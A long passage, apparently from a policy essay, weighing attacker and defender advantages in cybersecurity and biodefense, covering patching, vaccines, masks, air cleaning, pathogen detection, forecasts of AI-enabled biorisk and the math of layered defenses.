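Memory safety would not help with many of the flaws that attackers now use. Website software, mostly WordPress add-ons, accounts for a third of the vulnerabilities in VulnCheck's count. Programmers write these add-ons largely in PHP, which already protects memory. The usual problem is faulty logic, such as a page that does not check whether a visitor has permission to change it. Formal proofs could rule out some of these mistakes, but only where somebody has specified exactly what the program should allow.

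### The attacker's advantages and the defender's

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collects nine arguments that the defender has the advantage and nine that the attacker does. The arguments for the defender are that defenders design the network, can watch everything on it, can give their tools as much computing power as they can afford, can keep backups, and outnumber attackers. An attacker also has to get past every layer of defense, needs time to do it, risks retaliation, and is usually breaking the law.

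An attacker, however, needs only one success, chooses the target, timing and goal, and can find targets easily. Defenders have to keep their systems running and get approval for changes. They also repeat the same mistakes in many programs and depend on shared components.

AI may benefit defenders most by giving small organizations expert help they could never have hired. Lohn suggests that these organizations might even become harder to attack than large ones, since they have less to protect. But attackers have an advantage too, because their AI can fail many times with little consequence, while an AI that finds and repairs flaws has to be reliable.

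In one of Lohn's examples, a strong defensive AI finds and fixes a million weaknesses, while a weaker attacking AI finds a thousand. The outcome depends on how much their discoveries overlap. If both draw at random from the same large pool, and the defender has fixed a share s of it, the chance that none of the attacker's k discoveries still works is sᵏ. With 99% of the pool fixed and k = 1,000, that chance is about 0.004%. Even with 99.9% fixed, it is only 37%. But if the stronger AI finds everything that the weaker one does, the attacker has no working flaws left. The overlap therefore matters for security as well as for counting flaws, and nobody has measured it well. An attack that needs several flaws in a row is harder than this example implies.

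CSET concludes that there is no single answer, and that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers if they keep up with the discovery of new flaws. The 2026 figures suggest that a few large vendors are writing patches fast enough to keep up. Most organizations were already falling behind on installing patches before the surge.

### Do a few vendors make the target set bounded?

Relatively few companies could repair most computers. Lohn points out that a few developers make the main operating systems, a few cloud companies run software for many others, and a few firms supply most antivirus protection. Microsoft's 1,415 vulnerabilities in October would be about an eighth of those disclosed worldwide in a typical month.

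Cloud services also shorten the slowest step. When a company keeps its email on Microsoft's servers, Microsoft can install a patch once for all its customers, and the 43-day median no longer applies. Automatic updates do something similar for phones and browsers. Lohn thinks that if people come to reach most information through a few AI companies, the internet could become even more concentrated, and defenders could then focus on those critical points.

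The vulnerabilities attackers choose are less concentrated. Thousands of small developers write WordPress add-ons, and many have no security staff. A modest number of manufacturers make most routers and firewalls, but the devices sit in customers' offices, and the manufacturer may no longer support them. Customers of a cloud company can still choose weak passwords, give an AI agent too much access or hire an impostor.

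Because a handful of vendors supply software to many targets, far fewer organizations have to fix flaws than are exposed to them. Governments could require large vendors to update products automatically and support them for longer, which would protect many owners who will never install a patch on their own. But concentration also makes the remaining failures larger. A flaw or a faulty update at a central company reaches all of its customers at once, as the failure of Microsoft's email did.

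## Can whole populations be protected from an engineered pathogen?

Microsoft can install a patch once and protect everyone whose email runs on its servers. Doctors have no similar way to protect the world's eight billion people, nearly all of whom could catch a virus new to the human immune system. Vaccines and masks have to reach each person individually, and each mask has to fit its wearer. Many people live far from a clinic or don't want what it offers.

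### Contagious and non-contagious agents

Defending a scattered population is easier when the agent doesn't spread from person to person, as with anthrax or botulinum toxin. Such an agent harms only people exposed to it, so doctors can concentrate on them. After the anthrax letters of 2001, thousands of people who might have breathed in spores took antibiotics, and the number of infections stopped at 22.

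A single release can cause a global outbreak only if the agent is contagious. Infected people then spread it to others the attacker never came near, and some of those people carry it to other countries by plane.

Contagion doesn't guarantee a pandemic, though. In 2003 SARS infected about 8,100 people and killed 774, and health authorities stopped it within months without a vaccine or an effective drug. Patients were infectious mainly after they became visibly ill, so hospitals could isolate them in time. The virus that causes COVID-19 is closely related but spreads before symptoms appear. Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues (2025), in *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, expect an engineered pathogen to spread before symptoms appear too, and to evade vaccines. That is a guess about what attackers would want and could achieve, but a sensible basis for planning, because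 defenses that work against such a pathogen should also work against milder ones.

### How long a vaccine takes

The COVID-19 vaccines were developed faster than any before them. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Moderna designed its vaccine within two days, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the genome came out. Half the world's population had received at least one dose by about November 2021, but in low-income countries fewer than one person in ten had by the end of that year.

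The US government's 2022 biodefense strategy aims for a vaccine within 100 days and enough doses for the whole country 30 days later. Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND report, asked whether even that would be fast enough. They imagined a lethal airborne pathogen and estimated how soon it would infect half of the roughly 16 million American workers who keep food, water, power and other essentials running. If infections double every t_d days, the time for the infected share to grow from i₀ to i₁ is

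t = t_d · log₂(i₁ / i₀).

Starting from one infected worker and doubling every 3.43 days, infections would reach 8 million in 3.43 × log₂(8,000,000) ≈ 79 days. The vaccine would arrive at least seven weeks too late. To hold out for 130 days, the country would have to lengthen the doubling time to at least 5.7 days.

The estimate mixes very pessimistic assumptions with very optimistic ones. It takes the doubling time from the Chinese province of Hubei just after its lockdown began in January 2020 and keeps it constant, although the lockdown had nearly ended the outbreak there by late March. But it also assumes that the government responds fully as soon as the first patient dies and that everyone complies. The figure of 79 days is a believable order of magnitude rather than a forecast. The World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic 71 days after China first reported it.

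For the first months at least, people would have to rely on other defenses.

### Detection

Doctors usually discover a new disease when enough patients have symptoms they can't explain, which is late if people spread the disease before they feel ill. Metagenomic sequencing could give an earlier warning. As Grimm explains in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, it reads fragments of all the DNA and RNA in a sample, so it can detect a pathogen nobody was looking for. Falling costs have only recently made routine use affordable.

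Sewage is convenient to sample because it covers a whole city and nobody has to see a doctor. CASPER, a network that SecureBio describes in *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*, sequences it in several American cities. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) presents 1,206 of its samples, taken at 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025. That averages about one sample per site every two weeks, which is good for research but not yet frequent enough for an alarm system. Patel and colleagues recommend reading 145 billion genetic fragments every day from sewage at ten major international airports, plus 16 million longer ones from the noses of 10,000 volunteers.

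Earlier detection matters a great deal when infections grow exponentially. If infections double every 3.43 days, detecting an outbreak two weeks sooner means that about one-seventeenth as many people are infected at the time of detection. It is uncertain how much sooner sequencing would detect an outbreak. McLaren (2026), in *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*, warns that other microbes in a sample can obscure the virus, and that this can affect detection more than whose sewage is sampled.

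Someone also has to act on the alarm. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) imagines a case in which sewage from three large cities contains a respiratory virus that differs by 15% from any known influenza, but nobody is known to be sick. Either closing schools or waiting could be a very expensive mistake. The center argues that governments need decision rules, trained staff and response plans before the technology comes online, or they may end up with an "expensive data generator".

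### Masks and respirators

Masks work against any airborne pathogen, known or not, and people can wear them on the first day of an outbreak if they are stored nearby. Patel and colleagues favor elastomeric half-mask respirators, reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters. In tests that simulated work, people wearing them breathed in about one two-hundredth of the particles in the surrounding air. A version without an exhalation valve should filter the wearer's exhaled breath about as well.

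The report combines masks and air cleaning in one requirement. Let P_in be the factor by which a worker's mask cuts what they inhale, P_out the factor by which an infected colleague's mask cuts what they exhale, and λ the number of times an hour that the room gets the equivalent of a complete change of clean air. To protect workers from an extremely contagious pathogen in high-risk jobs,

P_in · P_out · λ ≥ 100,000 per hour.

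If two people each wear a mask with a protection factor of 200, the factors multiply to 40,000, and 2.5 air changes an hour would be enough. Cheap portable filters can provide that. But the result depends heavily on how well the masks fit. American regulators assign these masks a factor of only 10, a cautious figure meant to cover nearly all wearers. If both people got only that much protection, the room would need 1,000 air changes an hour, which is impossible in an ordinary building.

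Sixteen million masks would cost $400 million if the government bought them over several years, or $800 million if it bought them in a rush, and the air filters would cost another $500 million to $1 billion. Patel and colleagues found no evidence that the United States has enough of either. They know of no large purchase since the national stockpile ran a pilot program with valveless masks in 2021. The plan covers fewer than 5% of Americans, while everyone else stays at home. At $25 each, masks for all 340 million would cost $8.5 billion, and the filters need replacing every two to five years. Any rich country could afford that, but few governments keep paying for equipment that may never be used.

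Results outside the laboratory are much weaker. The largest randomized trial of masks during COVID-19 promoted them in Bangladeshi villages. Mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9%. Most of the masks were simple surgical ones, and most villagers still didn't wear any, so the trial measured the effect of a modest campaign rather than what a good respirator can do. More people would probably wear masks during an outbreak of a deadlier disease.

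### Cleaner air

Clean indoor air can protect people with almost no effort on their part. Lerner and colleagues point out that it can also do so before anyone has detected an outbreak, and without revealing which pathogens the government fears most. The simplest method is to open windows or run fans. They report that raising ventilation to 14 or 15 air changes an hour during a tuberculosis outbreak at a university led to 97% fewer infections among close contacts. But heating or cooling that much outdoor air is expensive in most climates.

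Filters and ultraviolet lamps avoid this expense. Far-UVC, a short-wavelength ultraviolet light, inactivates microbes in occupied rooms, and researchers believe it is relatively safe for skin and eyes. It also sets off chemical reactions in the air that can produce ozone and fine particles. Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*. In laboratory tests at intensities close to those now used in care homes, far-UVC had an effect equal to 35 to 184 air changes an hour.

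Three recent trials in care homes have tried to find out what such equipment achieves in practice:

| Equipment | Design | Change in infections |
|---|---|---|
| Portable air filters (Britain) | Randomized, 95 homes | No benefit found |
| Conventional ultraviolet (Australia) | Randomized, 4 homes | 9% fewer, possibly chance |
| Far-UVC in common rooms (Denmark) | Not randomized, 1 home against 10 | 88% fewer |
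| Far-UVC in common rooms and bedrooms (Denmark) | Not randomized, 1 home against 10 | 31% fewer, possibly chance |

Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) call their striking Danish result preliminary in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*. The home with lamps in more places did worse than the home with fewer, which suggests that something other than the light explains much of the difference. The infection count included urinary tract infections, many of which come from a patient's own bacteria. At least one of the researchers worked for the company that makes the lamps.

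Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues switched older germicidal UV lamps on and off in different parts of the same Australian care homes over 110 weeks (*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*). In a secondary analysis chosen after the fact, they found a statistically significant 12% reduction in acute respiratory infections. The lamps were only in shared areas, so they could not prevent infections that residents caught in their bedrooms.

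The British trial mostly shows how easily good equipment can be underused. According to CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes*, the researchers counted a home as compliant if its filters ran at least 20% of the time. Staff usually kept the filters on the quietest setting, and one resident went around switching them off to save electricity. Two outside scientists estimated that the filters provided one or two air changes an hour, while American health authorities recommend five.

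### Tests and treatments

A test lets infected people isolate before they feel ill. Laboratories had a test for COVID-19 within days of seeing the genome, but the American version was faulty for weeks, and cheap home tests became common only in 2021. The United States now aims to have a laboratory test for a specific new pathogen within 30 days and a rapid test within 90.

Slovakia tested most of its population with rapid tests in the autumn of 2020 and quarantined everyone who tested positive, along with their households. In the counties that did this twice, the share of people testing positive fell by 58% in a week. Other restrictions were in force at the same time, so the fall can't all be attributed to testing. Tests can also help in smaller settings. CIDRAP's *Point-of-care respiratory virus testing in nursing homes could prevent hospital transfers* describes a randomized trial in 20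 Toronto nursing homes, some of which were given testing machines so that staff didn't have to wait for an outside laboratory.

Treatments reach patients quickly only if they already exist. In June 2020 a British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. Paxlovid, a pill that targets the virus itself, cut hospital admissions and deaths by almost 90% in high-risk patients who took it early, but American regulators did not authorize it until December 2021, a year after the first vaccines. Treatments save lives but may do little to stop the spread, and a drug for one virus may be useless against another.

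### What can AI speed up?

Of these defenses, vaccines have the best measured effect on disease. The main trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine had about 43,000 participants. Eight vaccinated people fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 162 in the equally large placebo group, so the vaccine prevented 95% of cases.

AI may contribute most to design, but design took only two of the 326 days. If an AI system had done it instantly, Britain could have authorized the vaccine on 30 November instead of 2 December. This example somewhat understates AI's potential, because Moderna could work so fast only after years of research on related coronaviruses. For a less familiar virus, or one like HIV that still has no vaccine after decades of work, good design tools could save years. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend investing in prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses before an outbreak,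 and AI could help prepare these too. In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense also expects AI to speed up work on medical countermeasures and to spot unusual disease patterns across scattered health records.

The human trials are much harder to speed up. The main Pfizer-BioNTech trial took 16 weeks, largely because the researchers had to wait for enough participants to catch the disease. Computing can't shorten that wait, although a faster outbreak would. Drugs have the same problem. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring, in about 18 months, but the results of a trial in 71 patients didn't come out until 2025, several years later. Better models might save time indirectly by identifying candidates that fail less often.

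Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the government to prepare in advance so that the rest of the process takes less time. Major hospitals would keep staff and contracts ready for emergency trials, and companies would commit laboratories and factories to a reserve like the one that lets the US military call up civilian airliners. These preparations would probably help more than faster design, because factories, vials and refrigerators take a long time to build or buy. Political support is less certain. In August 2025 the US health department wound down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that was developed fastest in 2020.

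People also have to accept the vaccine. About one in five Americans never got a COVID-19 vaccine, even though it was free. Fear of a deadlier disease might change some minds, but a vaccine approved in 100 days might frighten people who thought the last one was rushed.

### Many people, few routes

Some biosecurity researchers think that judging the problem by the number of people to protect makes it look worse than it is, because a pathogen has only a few ways into the body. Rich countries have largely closed several of them by treating water, inspecting food and disinfecting surfaces. *The Four Pillars*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls breathing the weakest link, because lungs have a large surface area and nobody can stop breathing for long. If nearly every pandemic has to travel through the air, protection that works against anything airborne would restore a kind of chokepoint.

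This protection doesn't have to reach everyone. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. If measures cut transmission by shares a, b and c, and work independently, R falls from its starting value R₀ to

R = R₀ · (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c).

An outbreak dies out once R, the average number of people each case infects, is below 1. If R is 3, measures that together cut transmission by more than two-thirds will end the spread. Three measures that each cut it by 31% are enough if their effects multiply.

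| People infected by each case, without measures | Total cut needed | Cut needed from each of three measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | more than 50% | 21% |
| 3 | more than 67% | 31% |
| 6 | more than 83% | 45% |
| 15 (about the level of measles) | more than 93% | 60% |

A cut of this size is possible. New Zealand closed its borders and ordered nearly everyone to stay at home in March 2020, and by 8 June it had no active cases. The hope is to achieve the same with equipment instead of shutting down the country.

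The equipment works well enough in the laboratory, but the results of field trials fall far short. If the Bangladeshi and Australian results each represent a cut in transmission of roughly 9%, together they would lower an R₀ of 3 only to about 2.5. The outbreak would still grow, although the tenth round of infections would be about 9,000 people instead of 59,000. Most of the gap seems to come from people not wearing masks and from equipment that was weak, badly placed or turned off. That problem is more tractable than a pathogen that could get through a filter, but another twenty years of improving filters won't solve it.

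Air is only a partial chokepoint. An airborne pathogen has to pass through it to spread, but no small group of parties controls it, just as none controls the shop counters where forgers pass banknotes. Building codes could help by requiring air-cleaning equipment, since people spend about 90% of their time indoors and a landlord can install the equipment once for thousands of tenants. Homes are harder to protect because families share rooms and take their masks off.

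HIV, which spreads mainly through sex and blood, has killed more than 40 million people. It spread slowly enough for treatment to catch up, but only after many people had died. The reproduction number is not a useful guide if an organism can multiply in the environment, since people would keep catching it even if they never infected one another. Patel and colleagues include this case but are not confident that such a pathogen is possible. Their only advice for it is to test sealed shelters and full protective suits.

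### Does biology favor the attacker?

Another RAND report, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, concluded in August 2025 that biology currently favors the attacker. Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarizes its reasoning as five asymmetries:

- Pathogens spread exponentially, while vaccines and drugs have to go through discovery, testing, approval and manufacture.
- Causing an outbreak costs far less than defending everyone against one, and the cost of defense never ends.
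- There are more than 1,500 known human pathogens and countless possible variants. An attacker needs one, and defenders have to prepare for all of them.
- Attackers can fail repeatedly and try again, but one failure of defense could be a catastrophe.
- Defenders have more money, better laboratories and open access to science. This is the only asymmetry in their favor, and it may shrink as tools get cheaper and AI spreads.

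The first two are convincing. The third applies mainly to vaccines and drugs, because a respirator or an air filter doesn't have to match the pathogen. RAND's researchers recommend such broad defenses for this reason. The fourth is too strong. Aum's attempts show that attackers can fail and try again, but each attempt risks discovery. The end of SARS also shows that defenders can recover after a contagious disease has reached many countries.

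The overall judgment still looks right for now. The defenses that could change it are affordable, and most already exist, but hardly any country has bought enough of them. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt 1* quotes a similar view from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says that biology has an asymmetry between attack and defense but that future technology could conceivably shift it toward defense.

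### Deterrence by resilience

Better defenses might also deter some attackers. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, writing for Harvard's Belfer Center in August 2026, call this deterrence by resilience. A country that detects an outbreak early, keeps working through it and recovers quickly gives an adversary less reason to expect that a biological attack will succeed, spread or bring any advantage. The report also includes prevention and the ability to trace an attack to its source, which make an attack harder and riskier. It presents this strategy as a response to the growing weakness of the older approaches of blocking attacks outright and threatening to punish the attacker.

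RAND made a similar argument the same month. Its list of nine measures treats public health preparedness as both deterrence and a response to outbreaks, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). In *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* (2026), DiEuliis and Giordano agree that denying attackers success is important but think it is not enough by itself, partly because a weapons program can be hidden inside legitimate research and its effects may be delayed or ambiguous.

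Deterrence of this kind should work best on governments, because a failed attack wouldn't serve their goals and their intelligence services can judge another country's preparations. It is less likely to work on a cult that wants to bring about the end of the world, or on a lone attacker who overestimates what a pathogen can do, because neither is likely to check preparations such as mask stockpiles before attacking.

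Resilience is worth paying for even if it deters no one, because the same masks, clean air, tests and factories would help against the next natural pandemic. They take years to put in place, so governments would need to start while DNA screening and limits on AI models are still delaying an attack.

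## How many failures can each domain survive?

Masks, clean air and vaccines limit the harm of a biological attack that has already succeeded. Most other defenses, from plutonium vaults to DNA screening, are meant to make successful attacks rare. How rare they need to be depends on how much harm one does and how often people try.

### Repeated attempts

Let p be the leak rate and n the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that defenders stop all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

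1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a defense stops 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the defense would have to stop about 99.99% of attempts, letting through a hundredth as many.

| Share of attempts stopped | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 | In 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
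| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

This calculation is the right one when a single successful attack is a disaster. When each success does only a small harm H, defenders care more about the total loss, which averages n · p · H. A chain of shops that is offered 10,000 fake $20 bills a year and misses 1% of them is practically certain to accept some, but it loses only $2,000.

### When attempts affect one another

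Real attempts are seldom independent, and sometimes they succeed or fail together because they all depend on the same gap. Suppose a defense has a 1% chance of containing a hidden flaw that lets every attempt through, and otherwise stops them all. Its average leak rate is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1%, rather than the 63% it would be if the attempts were independent. If the flaw exists, all 100 succeed. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance that such a defense fails at all and understates how many attempts succeed when it does.

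Attackers also learn from their failures. If this raises the leak rate from 1% to 2% after the first 50 of 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 78%, rather than the 63% it would be at a constant 1%. Defenders can learn from the attempts they notice and push the rate back down.

Arrests help the defender by removing people who would have tried again. If police catch an attacker after a failed attempt with probability a, someone who would otherwise never give up eventually succeeds with probability

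p / (p + (1 − p) · a).

If defenses let through 1% of attempts and no one is arrested, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If one failure in ten leads to an arrest, the chance of eventual success is 9%, and if half do, it is 2%. Retries had the same effect in the DNA screening model, but here attackers stop because they are arrested.

### What one failure costs

| Domain | Typical cost of one failure | Recovery | Feedback for defenders |
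|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | Face value of one note | Immediate | Hundreds of thousands of fakes a year |
| Nuclear material | Small for a few grams, possibly a city for a bomb's worth | No way to undo an explosion | Few known cases |
| Computer systems | Disruption or theft at one organization, sometimes at thousands together | Usually days to weeks, but nobody can take back stolen data | Constant, though many attacks go unnoticed |
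| Contagious pathogen | From a few cases to millions of deaths | Months to years | Natural outbreaks, but almost no attacks |

Society already lives with many successful cyberattacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from mid-2026, cites nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The median expert in the survey expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. These sums are large, and many victims never report their losses, but losses on this scale don't threaten the American economy.

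The greater danger is that many organizations fail at once because they run the same software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update that crashed its customers' computers. The update hit 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*). CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, according to Neowin, but by then the computers had crashed.

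The CrowdStrike outage disrupted a quarter of the Fortune 500, including every airline on the list. The insurer Parametrix estimated these companies' losses at $5.4 billion, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024), and Parametrix's chief executive thought the worldwide total could reach $15 billion. Insurance was expected to cover only a small part of the losses, according to Gorelick (2024). CrowdStrike soon had more than 97% of the affected systems running again, though Microsoft expected the last ones to take weeks. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* found that industries dependent on physical computers took longer to recover than those using cloud systems.

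An attack can spread in a similar way. In 2017 NotPetya, Russian malware aimed at Ukraine, got into the networks of companies around the world and disrupted the shipping company Maersk's operations for days. A case study by Columbia SIPA (2022) stresses that dividing a network into separate parts and having a sound plan for recovering data limit such damage. Maersk was also lucky that a power cut in Ghana had taken one copy of a crucial database offline before the malware could reach it. The company rebuilt its network from that copy, the only one to survive.

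The losses also spread to companies that NotPetya never infected, so a count of infected computers would leave out these losses. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that disruption among the victims' customers amplified the initial fall in profits fourfold. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost the most.

So far, even the worst cyberattacks have been survivable. The Irregular Warfare Initiative counts 24 major cyber catastrophes since 1998 and argues that the damage from cyberattacks is usually limited. It estimates that all the cyberattacks on Ukraine between 2013 and 2020 did perhaps $720 million in economic damage. But attackers needed more skill in those years than they do now. The experts in the mid-2026 survey gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least one event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters most often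 expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that COVID-19 cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024, in addition to at least 7 million reported deaths. That is about 920 times the high estimate for the CrowdStrike outage. If the world were willing to accept one such outage a year, it could accept a COVID-sized pandemic about once every 920 years at the same average annual cost, which is a risk of 0.11% a year. Counting the deaths would lower the acceptable risk further.

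Nobody can count on containing a pathogen that spreads before symptoms appear, although many biological releases would do far less harm. Once such a pathogen has reached several countries, a second or third release might add little harm, so the chance of the first success matters most for this kind of attack.

### What frequent failures teach

Defenders learn from frequent small failures. Central banks examine hundreds of thousands of fakes a year, and security teams see attacks every day, so both can tell fairly soon whether a change has worked. People who guard against rare disasters can't learn that quickly. If a defense faces N attempts and none succeeds, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 / N of attempts would get through. To show that a filter stops 99.99% of attempts, they would need to see it stop about 30,000 in a row. NIST's monthly test of DNA screening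 scores 200 dangerous sequences, so a provider would need a perfect record for more than 12 years to show this.

The historical record is even less conclusive. No biological attack has caused a large epidemic in the past 80 years. By the same rule, and assuming that the risk stayed constant, this shows only that the annual risk was below about 4%. If the risk were 1.5% a year, there would still be a 30% chance of no such epidemic in 80 years.

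Nuclear guards have long faced this problem. Nuclear Engineering International describes armed staff who wait around the clock for an assault that will probably never come, which hurts morale, and owners who find it easy to put off expensive upgrades. Bunn and his co-authors wrote in 2016 that good security depends on people believing in the threat and never "forgetting to be afraid".

Governments usually improve security in response to disasters in other countries. *Threat Perceptions and Drivers of Change in Nuclear Security Around the World* (Bunn and Harrell, 2014) asked specialists from 18 countries to rate the causes of recent changes. Incidents abroad ranked first, above all the attacks of 11 September 2001, although those attacks involved no nuclear material. Incidents at home ranked second, followed by security reviews and the IAEA's recommendations. The biggest obstacle was the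 cost to operators. Specialists from Pakistan, Canada and Germany also said that the belief that existing measures were good enough was a dominant obstacle. Countries that had made progress were probably more likely to answer, so the survey may overstate progress.

It is encouraging that security reviews are on that list, because a government can order one without waiting for a catastrophe. NIST plans to pose as an adversary when it tests DNA suppliers, which would produce failures to learn from at almost no risk. Natural outbreaks also test hospitals, vaccines and detection, but they don't test whether screening or the police would have stopped an attacker. But the lessons fade. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that in 2025 the US health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, much of it for laboratories and disease monitoring, although a court blocked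 part of the cut.

### What forecasters expect

With so little experience to go on, researchers have asked people to estimate the risk of an epidemic. The main study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people who have done well in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated how likely people are to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how AI and various safeguards would change that. The table gives the median expert's answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, with the risk over ten years if the annual figure stayed the same.

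| Scenario | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

Mandatory screening of DNA customers and orders, together with protections that stop users from talking an AI model out of its refusals, would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But the study also assumed leading models would stay closed, and open-weight models now trail closed ones by only months. The experts' 0.4% estimate therefore applies to safer conditions than today's.

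These numbers deserve caution. Only 3% of the about 1,500 experts invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Most participants also thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Such a large error about the pace of AI gives some reason to doubt their estimates of its consequences, though those could still be right.

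A later survey is another reason to doubt that the 1.5% should be taken literally. By the time Parry and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters and specialists about the Active Site trial, AI had met the condition attached to that figure, yet the respondents' median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% after they learned how little AI had helped the novices. These were different respondents, but the definition was slightly broader because it also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage, which makes the low figure harder to explain. The estimate also covered laboratory accidents, so the risk from attacks alone would be lower.

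The forecasts varied widely around the median. In the first round, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, but this narrowed after the forecasters saw the trial and one another's forecasts. By their own estimates, the median would rise to 0.7% if a new trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the annual risk of a deliberately caused epidemic by multiplying the number of people able to make a virus by the share who would try, the share whom nobody would catch or stop, and the chance that the release would start an epidemic. For lone attackers and very small groups, the risk was 0.15%, rising to 1.0% (90% range 0.15% to 13%) if AI became a capable coach for both laboratory work and planning. He put the chance that a release would start an epidemic at about 20%, so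 these figures imply one release every 130 years or so without the AI coach and one every 20 years with it. Multiplying separate estimates lets critics identify which number they disagree with.

It can take many years to find out whether people who forecast catastrophes are any good at it. In 2005, experts surveyed by Senator Richard Lugar put the average chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 29%, according to HSToday. No attack happened, but that doesn't prove them wrong, because an event with a 29% chance fails to happen 71% of the time.

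### Can punishment replace blocking?

Catching attackers can make up for a leaky filter. In the earlier example, where the filter let through 1% of attempts, raising the arrest rate after failures from 10% to 50% cut an attacker's chance of eventual success from 9% to 2%. Improving the filter fivefold, to stop 99.8% of attempts, would have achieved about the same at the original 10% arrest rate. Counterfeiters face this kind of risk, since nearly all American counterfeiting arrests end in conviction.

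Punishment works less well against hackers. The FBI blamed North Korea for the October 2026 theft from Binance, as The Record reported the following month, but it can't arrest a government, and many criminal hackers live in countries that won't hand them over. Attribution (working out who was responsible) is therefore much more common than punishment. Hackers also lose little when an attack fails, and failed attacks are hard to notice.

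Attribution is slow in biology. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that it took nearly 20 years to attribute a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk to an accident at a weapons plant. The FBI named its suspect in the anthrax letters after seven years, and the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. Investigators need early samples, reference material to compare them with, and a record of how the disease spread. Police want to preserve samples as evidence while doctors want to share them quickly, so they can hinder each other.

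AI may help trace engineered DNA to the laboratory that made it, because laboratories have habits in how they assemble DNA. In a 2020 competition, a machine-learning system identified the right laboratory for 81.9% of engineered plasmids, which are small rings of DNA. That accuracy is impressive for an investigative lead but far too low to support accusing a foreign government. Such a system can also identify only laboratories in its training data, and those that handle the most dangerous pathogens are largely missing from public collections.

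Even perfect attribution would have limits. An arrest after a failed attempt prevents the next one, but it can't undo the successful release of a pathogen. The threat of punishment has to deter people before they attack, and it works best on those who expect to survive and care about what happens to them.

### Layers that fail together

If no single defense can reach 99.99%, defenders can put several in a row. Engineers often picture these as slices of Swiss cheese: each has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. If layer i misses a share mᵢ of attacks and the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all of them is the product

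m₁ · m₂ · m₃ · …

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layered defenses but nobody says how much each layer adds. That depends on whether the layers fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, they do so 10% of the time, and nine of the ten add nothing.

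Multiplying the layers' miss rates can greatly underestimate how many attackers get through, even when the layers' failures only partly overlap. If three layers each miss 10% of attackers and fail independently, one attacker in 1,000 gets past all three. But if one attacker in 20 is an insider whom every layer trusts, and each layer misses only about 5% of everyone else, each layer still misses 10% overall, while about 5% of attackers get past all three. That is 50 times as many as if the layers failed independently.

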